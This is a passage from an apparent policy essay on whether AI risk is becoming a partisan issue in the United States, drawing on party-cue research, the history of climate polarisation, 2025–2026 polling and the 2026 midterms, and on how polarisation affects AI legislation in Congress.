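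His figures probably overstate how far ordinary voters follow a cue. He picked a small number of committed partisans, and the reports included quotations from politicians as well as their positions. When he dropped the quotations and tested 29 more liberals, news of Democratic opposition lowered support for the generous plan from 5.20 to 4.07, or about 1.1 points. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, found a smaller effect among 773 American adults in January 2021. Learning where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on five real issues moved people about half a point on a seven-point scale, and roughly half of that change remained three days later. Even half a point may be high for a typical issue, since Tappin and Hewitt chose issues on which earlier research had found at least moderate effects. Cues also have less influence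 on issues that a person considers important, according to *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*

### Do cues stop people from listening?

Voters might follow their leaders and still take notice of evidence. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) summarises a study that tested this. In September 2021, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand surveyed more than 5,000 Trump and Joe Biden voters, covering 24 policy issues. Before giving an opinion, each person saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that a Senate report had found waterboarding of terrorist suspects to be a poor source of intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump favoured waterboarding.

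The leader's position moved opinion, as in earlier studies, but people shifted towards the argument by a similar amount whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis and found that the result held under several further checks. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, their account for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Tappin and Rand conclude that arguments can still change minds, "even if only a little bit at a time".

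This is good news for campaigners who rely on evidence, but a party cue can still outweigh a good argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter starts at 4 on a seven-point scale of support for AI safety tests. A good argument adds 0.3, and a party leader's opposition subtracts 0.5. The leader's opposition doesn't weaken the argument's effect, but the voter still ends at 3.8, below where they started. Real leaders also repeat their positions, and friendly media supply reasons for them. Tappin and his colleagues acknowledge that their survey left out that kind of reinforcement.

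Opposition between the parties may itself strengthen party cues. Halber, in *Study*, quotes a 2012 Northwestern University study which concluded that polarisation gives party endorsements more influence relative to substantive information, and makes people more confident in the opinions they form that way. If so, evidence about AI would be most likely to persuade people if it reached them before the parties took opposed positions.

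Telling people more about a policy can weaken the influence of party cues. Tappin and Mckay's *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) found this effect in two large experiments, while getting people to think harder did not weaken the cues. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) adds that the strength of the information effect varied by issue, and that some voters may search the details for new signs of what their group thinks. But in other experiments, partisans who received much more information about a bill were still not much less likely to follow a prominent leader of their own party.

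Cues can also bring the parties closer together. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) played excerpts from real speeches about immigration to more than 13,000 Republicans and Democrats during the 2020 election. Some heard Trump or Obama, and others heard an actor read the same words without learning whose they were. In nearly all cases, most of the persuasion came from the words alone. The speaker's identity added to the effect only when participants heard a president from their own party take an unexpected position, as when Republicans heard Trump speak in favour of immigrants. In those cases, it accounted for between 44 and 60 per cent of the change in belief. The speeches that went against party lines reduced the gap between the parties by 30 per cent.

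A field trial on COVID-19 vaccination gives weaker support. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) describes a $100,000 campaign that showed millions of YouTube users a 27-second compilation of Trump's comments in favour of the vaccine. The researchers estimate that the campaign led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county that received it. If the campaign had no effect, chance would still produce a rise at least that large almost 10 per cent of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

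### Defending the group

Cohen's students may have treated their party as a useful source of information. The legal scholar Dan Kahan proposed instead that people reason in ways that protect their standing in a group. Someone who changes their mind about gun policy or climate change has almost no effect on either, but may lose friends for doing so.

Kahan and colleagues tested this in "Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" with 1,111 American adults. Some saw figures from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The trial counts against the cream, because 75 per cent of its users improved, against 84 per cent of the other patients. The cream can still look effective because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same kind of figures about crime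 in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

People who were good with numbers solved the skin-cream problem more often. On the handgun problem, they did much better when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't, and this gap was wider for them than for people with weak numerical skills. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people with strong numerical skills use them selectively, to defend what their side believes. That would be discouraging for any campaign that hopes to settle disputes through education.

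Later researchers have not confirmed that the bias grows with numerical skill. Persson and colleagues (2021) found no clear evidence of this in a preregistered replication, meaning that they fixed their analysis plan in advance. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. People may still read figures in their side's favour, but there is little reason to think that greater numerical skill makes them do so more.

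James Druckman and Mary McGrath also questioned the motive. In a 2019 review of research on climate opinion, they argued that the same patterns would appear if everyone wanted the truth but trusted different sources. Ann and Ben did not need group loyalty to draw opposite conclusions from one company's announcement. The argument fits Kahan's experiment less well, because he asked people what the figures showed, not whether to believe them. Still, someone who honestly expects a certain answer may be slower to check a table that seems to confirm it.

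DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians.

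On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw this one, so the warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. Without the warning, 34.4 per cent of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who saw it. People who saw the warning also wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison take as a sign that they were defending their party. But if loyalty were the cause, one would expect the warning to have a larger effect on strong partisans and on people who distrusted the other party, and it had no reliably larger effect on either group. It could instead have worked by making ChatGPT seem less trustworthy.

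The two causes need different remedies. A report from an organisation that both sides trust should help against distrust, but people who fear for their place in the group may resist it until someone else in the group accepts it. The experiments so far don't show which cause is more common. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, at least, most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning.

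### Disliking the remedy

In "Solution Aversion" (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested whether people doubt a problem because they dislike the policies they associate with it. They gave participants a scientific statement that average temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit in the twenty-first century. Some participants also read about government regulation as a remedy, while others read about a free-market approach, such as American companies profiting from green technology. When the remedy was regulation, 22 per cent of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55 per cent when it was the free market. Democrats' answers hardly differed between the two groups.

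Democrats can do this too. In another experiment, Campbell and Kay described violent home break-ins and proposed either stricter or looser gun laws as the answer. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the number of break-ins when the proposed answer was looser gun laws.

Whether a problem exists doesn't depend on how undesirable its remedy is, but Campbell and Kay's participants apparently let their view of the remedy affect their belief in the problem. The experiments also allow a more charitable reading, in which people who see climate science next to a call for regulation take the author for a political opponent and trust the science less. The remedy would then be acting as a party cue, and the result would be another case of the differing trust that Druckman and McGrath describe. Either way, a campaigner who warns of extinction and calls for a worldwide halt in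 AI development in the same message may lose people who would have accepted the warning on its own.

### How climate change became a party issue

Climate change did not start as a partisan issue in the United States. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president he signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and the Senate approved it without serious opposition. Even in the first big fight, in 1997, senators from both parties voted together, 95 to 0, against joining any climate treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the American economy.

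The Kyoto Protocol of that year did exempt developing countries from binding cuts. Bill Clinton's Democratic administration signed it anyway, and in 2001 the Republican George W. Bush rejected it. Not all Republicans followed him. Senator John McCain sponsored a bill to cap emissions in 2003, which lost by 43 votes to 55, and promised a cap again as the Republican presidential candidate in 2008. The parties split on the issue soon afterwards. In 2009 only eight House Republicans voted for a Democratic bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, and the Senate never voted on it.

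Voters had begun to divide by party before then. In Gallup's polls of the late 1990s, Democrats and Republicans were within a few percentage points on whether global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said that it had, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans, although the scientific evidence had become stronger in the meantime. Republican voters were turning away from this view while their party was about to nominate a man who wanted to cap emissions, so it is hard to explain the change as voters copying a united leadership.

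Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed decades of American climate coverage in "Party Cues in the News" (2021) and found that Democratic politicians' calls for action were much more prominent than Republican politicians' denials. Republican voters' scepticism followed these Democratic messages, and a survey experiment gave consistent results. On this account, Republican voters formed their position largely in reaction to the Democrats'. Similarly, in experiments during the 2008 presidential election, an endorsement from the other party's candidate pushed voters away from a policy, while one from their own candidate did not win them over.

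The news data can't prove that the Democratic messages caused the change. Democrats talk most about the climate when they have a bill to pass, which is also when its opponents campaign hardest. The finding is still awkward for advocates of any cause, because a politician can make an issue more partisan just by championing it loudly.

Companies that sold or burned fossil fuels paid for much of the opposition to climate action. Oil, coal and car companies belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding limits on emissions from 1989 until 2002. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising "uncertainties in climate science". The sociologist Robert Brulle later counted 91 organisations that opposed climate action and put their combined income at just over $900 million a year between 2003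 and 2010. Many of these groups also worked on other subjects, so only part of that sum went on climate campaigns.

Another sociologist, Justin Farrell, compared more than 40,000 documents that 164 climate-sceptical organisations produced between 1993 and 2013 to see how funding affected their message. Groups funded by ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations were more likely to have written texts that polarised the debate, and their themes changed over time in ways that the other groups' did not. The pattern suggests that donors helped to shape the message, although they may also have picked groups already moving in that direction.

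Merkley and Stecula doubt that sceptical groups reached many people through the mainstream press, which their earlier study had found featured politicians far more than organised sceptics. Money could still have influenced voters indirectly, through conservative media or Republican politicians who feared a well-funded challenger.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay addressed to people who work on AI risk, uses this history as a warning. It notes that climate campaigners had a universal message, protecting everyone's children, and the parties still split. The essay blames industry money, remedies that resembled what the left already wanted, and activists who also took up every other left-wing cause. It gives no data to support the last explanation, and Republican opinion could have moved the same way even if the activists had campaigned only on climate.

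### Where AI resembles climate change and where it differs

The remedies for AI risk, like those for climate change, include regulation of large companies and coordination between countries. If Campbell and Kay are right, people who dislike these measures will be inclined to doubt the danger. AI companies also have a lot to lose from regulation, and the Leading the Future network is already spending heavily to keep federal rules light.

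People have begun to attach party labels to AI too. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Trump has often called AI "woke" and issued an order against such bias in government systems, while prominent Democrats have worried about racial and gender bias, and some left-wing organisers urge people to cancel ChatGPT. These disputes aren't about loss of control or extinction, but people who come to see chatbots as the other party's product might also distrust anything the companies say about risk.

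AI has prominent critics in both parties. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* lists the Republicans Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis among politicians who are seriously worried about it. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders speaks about the danger. Restricting AI can also appeal to conservatives who distrust Silicon Valley, though the wish to beat China is a reason to oppose restrictions. One reader of the essay predicted that people would divide into nationalists and internationalists, a split that could run through both parties.

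The AI industry is also more divided in public than the oil industry was. Anthropic, for example, warns about the kind of systems it builds and funds support for candidates who favour oversight. A voter who wants to dismiss AI risk therefore has to explain why the people selling the product keep raising it. Many explain it with Ben's theory that the warnings are advertising.

Neither difference is certain to last, because both were once true of climate change. BP and Shell had left the Global Climate Coalition by 1998, and John McCain was still promising to cap emissions in 2008. The parties took about two decades after George H. W. Bush's 1988 campaign promise to separate almost completely. AI has the attention of many more voters than climate change had in 1988, and AI companies are already funding election campaigns, so AI's critics may have less time before the parties divide.

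## Where American parties and voters stand on AI risk

Democratic and Republican voters are about equally worried about AI. They disagree more about what the country should give up to make it safer, and party leaders disagree more than voters do.

### How worried each party's voters are

In a national poll conducted in April 2025 by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). The poll also found that 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans supported strict government regulation of AI. Eichen and colleagues had expected a wider gap, since Republicans are usually much warier of regulating business. When they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology, party had no significant effect on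 views about regulation.

That last result is weaker than it seems. Most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so holding ideology constant removes much of what people mean by a partisan difference. Conservative Democrats may well agree with conservative Republicans about AI, but there aren't many conservative Democrats.

A later poll seems to show the parties much further apart. Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. But the two polls asked different questions, so the gap did not necessarily grow from 7 points to about 25 in the year and a half between them. Someone can think that AI threatens humanity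 and still approve of its pace, for example because they want the United States to stay ahead of China.

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that the share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in June 2025. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats until then, but the share who were more concerned fell by 9 points after 2023, to 50 per cent.

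Republicans were 13 points more concerned about AI than Democrats in 2023 and one point less concerned in 2025. The parties may only have been passing each other rather than reaching agreement, and another change of that size would leave Democrats far ahead. Republicans may have relaxed because their own president took office in 2025 and promoted AI, but that can't fully explain the change, because Democrats' concern rose fastest while a Democrat was president. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of all adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, almost the same as a year earlier. The national figure could stay level even if the parties were moving in opposite directions.

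A second series, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares surveys of about 1,300 adults from February and March 2026 and from June and July, with nearly all the same respondents. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years fell from 45 to 41 per cent among Democrats and from 38 to 36 per cent among Republicans. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77 to 80 per cent among Democrats and from 53 to 58 per cent among Republicans. These changes are small enough to be chance, and they give no sign that the parties were moving apart. But the interviews ended in July, before the September resignation at Anthropic that set off loud Democratic demands for regulation.

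A Democrat who says the government has done too little to regulate AI is judging the Trump administration as well as expressing worry about AI. Answers about trust also depend partly on who is in power. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes Democrats' greater doubt about the government as a recent change. Democrats want more regulation from a government they trust less, so they might change their answers on both regulation and trust if their party won the presidency, even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

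None of these repeated questions mentions extinction. The closest comparison by party comes from YouGov, which found that 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. That question didn't mention AI, and some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

### How the question changes the answer

The share of Americans who fear that AI will end humanity ranges from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds, depending on the question. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) cites a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A person who puts the chance at one in ten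 could reasonably call it a real possibility but not likely. YouGov (2025) found that 43 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, up from 37 per cent three months earlier. People who say they are concerned may mean that the event is probable or only that it would be terrible.

Pollsters also get different results when they let people reject both parties. In April 2026, 51 per cent of voters told Fox News (2026) that the Democrats would handle AI better, and 46 per cent chose the Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, which let people answer "neither", about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, describes a similar mood in an NBC News survey from March. Many voters in the Fox News poll had probably just picked the party they usually support,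 without having taken sides on AI.

Polls on preemption are even easier to use selectively. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52 per cent chose the federal government and 15 per cent the states. Soon afterwards, YouGov (2026) found that 31 per cent supported the federal government "blocking states from passing their own laws", 40 per cent opposed it and 30 per cent weren't sure. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, reported from its own polling in 2025 that Americans rejected preemption by three to one. The question was about adding preemption to the annual defence bill, so some people may have disliked the method as much as the policy.

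The institute was not a neutral sponsor. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, its researchers Toscano and Stone (2026) accuse Republican leaders of trying to "jam" preemption into bills that Congress had to pass. This doesn't make the institute's numbers false, but sponsors choose the wording of questions and which results to headline. An AI company could likewise select from Annenberg's figures and announce that Americans prefer federal leadership by more than three to one. Both headlines would omit the roughly three in ten who have no opinion, but both would be accurate, since a person can want Washington to lead and still want states to keep their own laws.

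### What voters would give up

Voters in both parties want much the same things from AI policy. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. Eighty per cent chose protecting the public, including 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans, and 19 per cent chose promoting innovation.

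Few Republican voters oppose all AI regulation. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), only 13 per cent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 thought the federal government should stay out of regulating AI. About three-quarters wanted it to impose strict rules or set broad principles. That figure combines two quite different positions, however, because many AI companies could accept broad principles.

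Democrats and Republicans differ more over questions that involve a trade-off than over whether human control of AI is important. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats said the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans said it should act independently. In Politico's September poll, Americans were divided over whether to slow AI down if it meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead over countries such as China. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll of supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, in which nearly 55 per cent wanted companies to continue developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations and 27 per cent preferred a pause.

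Many Democrats and Republicans seem to agree that the danger from AI is real but disagree about what would have to be given up to reduce it. Someone who thinks losing to China would be a disaster may be persuaded less by further tests of AI models than by evidence that China would also stop. An international treaty requires a slowdown and cooperation with other governments, the two demands most likely to divide voters by party, whereas audits and incident reports require neither.

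Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat it as a top issue. In the poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain describes, from late May and early June 2026, 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. About 2 per cent did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely. Some may have called extinction likely without much thought. Others may feel helpless, like the Minnesota truck driver who told AP, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

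AI is a low priority for most voters, which has kept it out of their party loyalties but also means few hold firm views on it. Cohen's welfare experiments suggested that people with unsettled views are the most likely to adopt a position because their party has taken it.

### What politicians have said

President Trump's position has been fairly consistent. He wants American companies to build AI quickly, opposes slowing down because China might gain an advantage, and tried to stop states from regulating the industry. After Republican leaders twice failed to get Congress to preempt state AI laws in 2025, he ordered his officials to propose a national framework that would be "minimally burdensome" for AI companies. He also promoted data centres. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that he said Americans who want to live in "squalor"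 shouldn't have one.

Many Republicans did not follow him. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws, as did state attorneys general and legislators from both parties. Senator Josh Hawley went furthest on the risk of losing control of AI, introducing a bill in 2025 with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme. In 2026, as local anger over data centres grew, many Republican candidates for Congress distanced themselves from unrestricted construction.

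Democrats had no common position in 2025 and early 2026. Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed California's SB 1047 the year before, signed the milder SB 53 in September 2025. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, celebrated Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on data centres in his state. A few months later Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, called for a national moratorium on building data centres. Both sides of the AI industry also backed Democratic candidates. Miller and colleagues mention Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who held off a progressive challenger with money from the Public First network, and Jared Moskowitz of Florida, whom Leading the Future supported.

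By autumn 2026, many Democrats were campaigning against large technology companies. Sherrod Brown, running for senator in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, running for governor in Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns. Annie Andrews, who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, promised to protect children online and keep phones out of schools. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel ran for the House on his record of supporting state AI laws. The industry's richest donors gave mainly to Republicans, which made it easier for Democrats to attack the companies and Republicans together.

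Most of these campaigns were about electricity, children and the power of billionaires. A candidate can campaign on these issues and win without having a view on whether AI systems might escape human control.

### The election of November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and campaigners soon claimed the result as a victory. Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future had spent heavily to defeat in a New York primary, called an alliance with the worst of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". Shaunna Thomas, the founder of a super PAC that supports regulation, called siding with the technology companies a catastrophe.

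The evidence on data centres gives them some support. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters said data centres were a major factor. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, and most of those opponents voted for Democrats. An August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in The Conversation, found that opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 per cent to 25. Opposition was still associated with Democratic voting after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic differences.

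This doesn't prove that data centres won votes. Democratic candidates attacked the projects all year, so some people who already intended to vote for them may have adopted their position. Republican opinion is harder to explain this way, because the Republican president was promoting data centres. Between early spring and summer, opposition to a local data centre rose from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats in Annenberg's surveys, and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans. The Republican shift shows that people's fears about their own neighbourhood can outweigh a party leader's position.

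CBS News reports that those Republicans mostly still voted Republican. Ballot measures let voters decide on data centres more directly, without having to choose a party. Voters approved limits in 40 of 41 cases, including in Kansas and North Dakota, which usually vote Republican. Some of the measures were only loosely about AI, such as the one in Kansas, which banned a type of battery storage.

A vote against a data centre is also poor evidence of what the voter thinks about AI risk. In a survey reported in The Conversation, respondents explained their views in their own words, and 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry, and they may not have been thinking of extinction.

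Voters had bigger reasons than AI to vote against Republicans. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes an AP survey of about 80,000 voters, most of whom named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. About four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to Trump, and just under two in ten to support him. CBS News (2026) attributes the Republican losses to the same economic issues that had helped Trump win in 2024. The president's party loses House seats in nearly every midterm election, so Democrats would probably have gained some even if nobody had mentioned AI.

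Politicians may act on the campaigners' interpretation anyway. Senator Ed Markey told Miller and colleagues that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we’ll be printing". Brad Carson of Public First expects candidates from both parties to be more critical of the industry by 2028, though he runs a group that supports such candidates. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said the promise to beat China "did not resonate at all" where her party needed it. If other Republicans agree with her, the parties could move closer together. Trump showed no sign of this in the days after the election, when he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

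### How partisan AI risk is now

One way to compare the polls is to ask how well a person's answer reveals their party. Suppose a room holds equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and we guess that everyone who gives the answer more common among Democrats is a Democrat and everyone else a Republican. We will be right 50 per cent of the time plus half the gap between the parties. In the 2024 presidential election, about 95 per cent of each party's supporters voted for its candidate, so guessing from someone's vote would have been right about 95 per cent of the time. AI questions do much worse:

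| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 50.5% |
| Protecting the public should come before innovation (May 2026) | 83% | 77% | 53% |
| AI will threaten humanity's future (April 2025) | 60% | 53% | 53.5% |
| Government should regulate AI strictly (April 2025) | 66% | 54% | 56% |
| The US should coordinate with other countries (May 2026) | about 60% | about 40% | about 60% |
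| Government has done too little to regulate AI (June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 61% |
| AI is developing too fast (autumn 2026) | about 75% | about 50% | about 62% |

Voters' party is almost unrelated to whether they think AI is dangerous. It is slightly more related to their views on how fast AI should develop and whether to work with other countries, but a guess at someone's party based on those views would still be wrong about four times in ten. On the evidence so far, AI risk therefore fails the first condition for a partisan issue among voters. However, the figures on humanity's future date from April 2025, and the parties' views may have changed since.

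Politicians are closer to meeting the second condition, that party leaders take opposed sides. Trump defends the AI industry against restrictions, while many leading Democrats want to investigate and restrain it. Politicians have not yet split by party over extinction risk, and Hawley and Sanders are both more worried about it than most of their colleagues. But voters may soon stop treating extinction risk and regulation of the industry as separate subjects. From January 2027 Democrats will run the committees that can summon AI executives, and people who watch the hearings will learn which side each party takes.

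## What polarisation does to AI legislation

Democrats can hold hearings on AI without help from Republicans. To pass a law in the new Congress, they will need votes from some Republican senators, and then either President Trump's signature or enough additional Republican votes to override his veto. The further the parties divide over AI, the harder those votes will be to find.

### Where a bill can stop

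A bill normally has to pass a committee and then a full vote in both the House and the Senate. Leaders of the majority party decide what gets a vote, so they can block a bill by not scheduling it. In September 2026 a group of House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson was still not promising any legislation two weeks later.

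Senators in the minority can also use the filibuster, which means prolonging debate so that a bill never reaches a final vote. Ending a filibuster normally takes 60 of the 100 senators. If the president then vetoes the bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, applies these thresholds to the new Congress, in which Democrats will have 56 senators, including two independents, and an estimated 259 House members:

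| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 | 0% |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% |

The table assumes that every member votes and no Democrat defects. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Stevenson that few senators are now near the ideological centre, so a bill written to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. A dozen would be enough to override a veto in the Senate if they still supported the bill after their own president had rejected it.

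Republicans have the same difficulty. Even if they could get a vote on a bill to preempt state AI laws, their 44 senators would need 16 Democrats to join them. When each party can block the other, existing law stays in force. AI developers then have few federal duties, which suits companies that want light rules, but the state laws that many of those companies dislike also remain.

The main way round the filibuster is budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority. It can distort policy, because a party has to present what it wants as a tax or spending measure. In 2025, Senate Republicans who wanted to stop states from regulating AI tied the ban to federal broadband grants so that it could stay in a budget bill. If Democrats used reconciliation, Trump could still veto their bill.

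### Does polarisation cause deadlock?

Measuring deadlock is harder than counting laws. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew counted important laws passed since the Second World War and found about as many when the parties shared power as when one party held both Congress and the presidency. Binder objected that a count of laws passed is of little use without a list of what Congress might have done. She compiled a list of issues from the unsigned editorials of the New York Times, checked which ones Congress had dealt with, and measured deadlock as the share it had not.

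On this measure, deadlock rose as moderate members became rarer. Binder reported in "Polarized We Govern?" (2014) that deadlock had at times affected nearly three-quarters of the most prominent issues. The newspaper's editors may have wanted laws that many Americans did not, and someone who thinks Congress should leave an issue alone would not call its inaction a failure.

James Curry and Frances Lee are more optimistic in *The Limits of Party* (2020). They found that most laws, including most landmark laws, still pass with votes from both parties. Majority parties have become more united since the 1980s but no better at enacting their programmes. They often fail because their own members disagree, as Republicans did over health care in 2017.

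Both findings can be true. Suppose Congress faces 20 major issues and passes laws on five of them, each with votes from both parties. Deadlock is then 75 per cent, although every law is bipartisan. The filibuster makes this pattern likely, because it blocks most one-party bills before the final vote. Curry and Lee's evidence therefore shows that a sponsor who wants a law, and not just a vote, should usually look for partners in the other party, but it doesn't show that polarisation is harmless.

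### Quiet bills and party causes

Some observers think Congress does its best work when it gets little public attention, an idea the writers Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias called "Secret Congress" in 2021. In December 2020, for example, Congress banned many surprise medical bills as part of a large spending package while the press was focused on the disputed presidential election.

Lee had already found evidence for one reason this might work. In "Dividers, Not Uniters" (2008), a study of Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, she showed that senators divided more by party when an issue was on the president's agenda, even when the issue had little to do with ideology. The other party is reluctant to hand the president a public win, but it has less reason to oppose an obscure bill.

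But bills may be obscure because nobody objects to them, in which case publicity would do little harm. A reform that threatens powerful interests may also need a party prepared to spend years on it. The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health reform, needed the votes of all 60 members of the Democratic caucus to overcome a Senate filibuster in December 2009. Party backing isn't always enough, since Bill Clinton's health plan never reached a final vote although Democrats controlled Congress. A large reform can also pass with support from both parties, as the highly publicised Civil Rights Act of 1964 did with many votes from each.

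Another drawback of keeping AI bills quiet is that lobbyists still follow them. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, tried to use the annual defence bill to give American companies priority over Chinese buyers for advanced AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chipmaker Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got the measure removed.

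By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three sets of chip controls in the defence bill, including a successor to Banks's proposal, though Congress had yet to pass it. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had backed one of the three by 42 votes to 2 in January.

In this case publicity helped, because both parties were angry with the same company. Party leaders seem to hurt a bill when they take opposite sides on it, which publicity encourages but doesn't guarantee. These controls are also an easy test, because their main purpose is to hold back China, which members of both parties want.

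### What decided the main AI fights

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made companies tell the government when they trained very large models and share the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he did not need a vote in Congress. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

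Party division explains most of this reversal, although some of Trump's donors in the technology industry also disliked the order. Biden had combined the safety tests with measures on civil rights and workers, which gave Republicans more to object to. The order was also easier to undo than a statute, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order without Congress, whereas repealing the same duties in a statute would normally take 60 votes in the Senate.

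Party affiliation explains little about the dispute over California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models adopt safety plans and be able to shut those models down. A Democratic legislature passed the bill in 2024, and a Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump, supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, joined OpenAI, Google and Meta in opposing it. Newsom said he objected to rules based on a model's size instead of how people used it.

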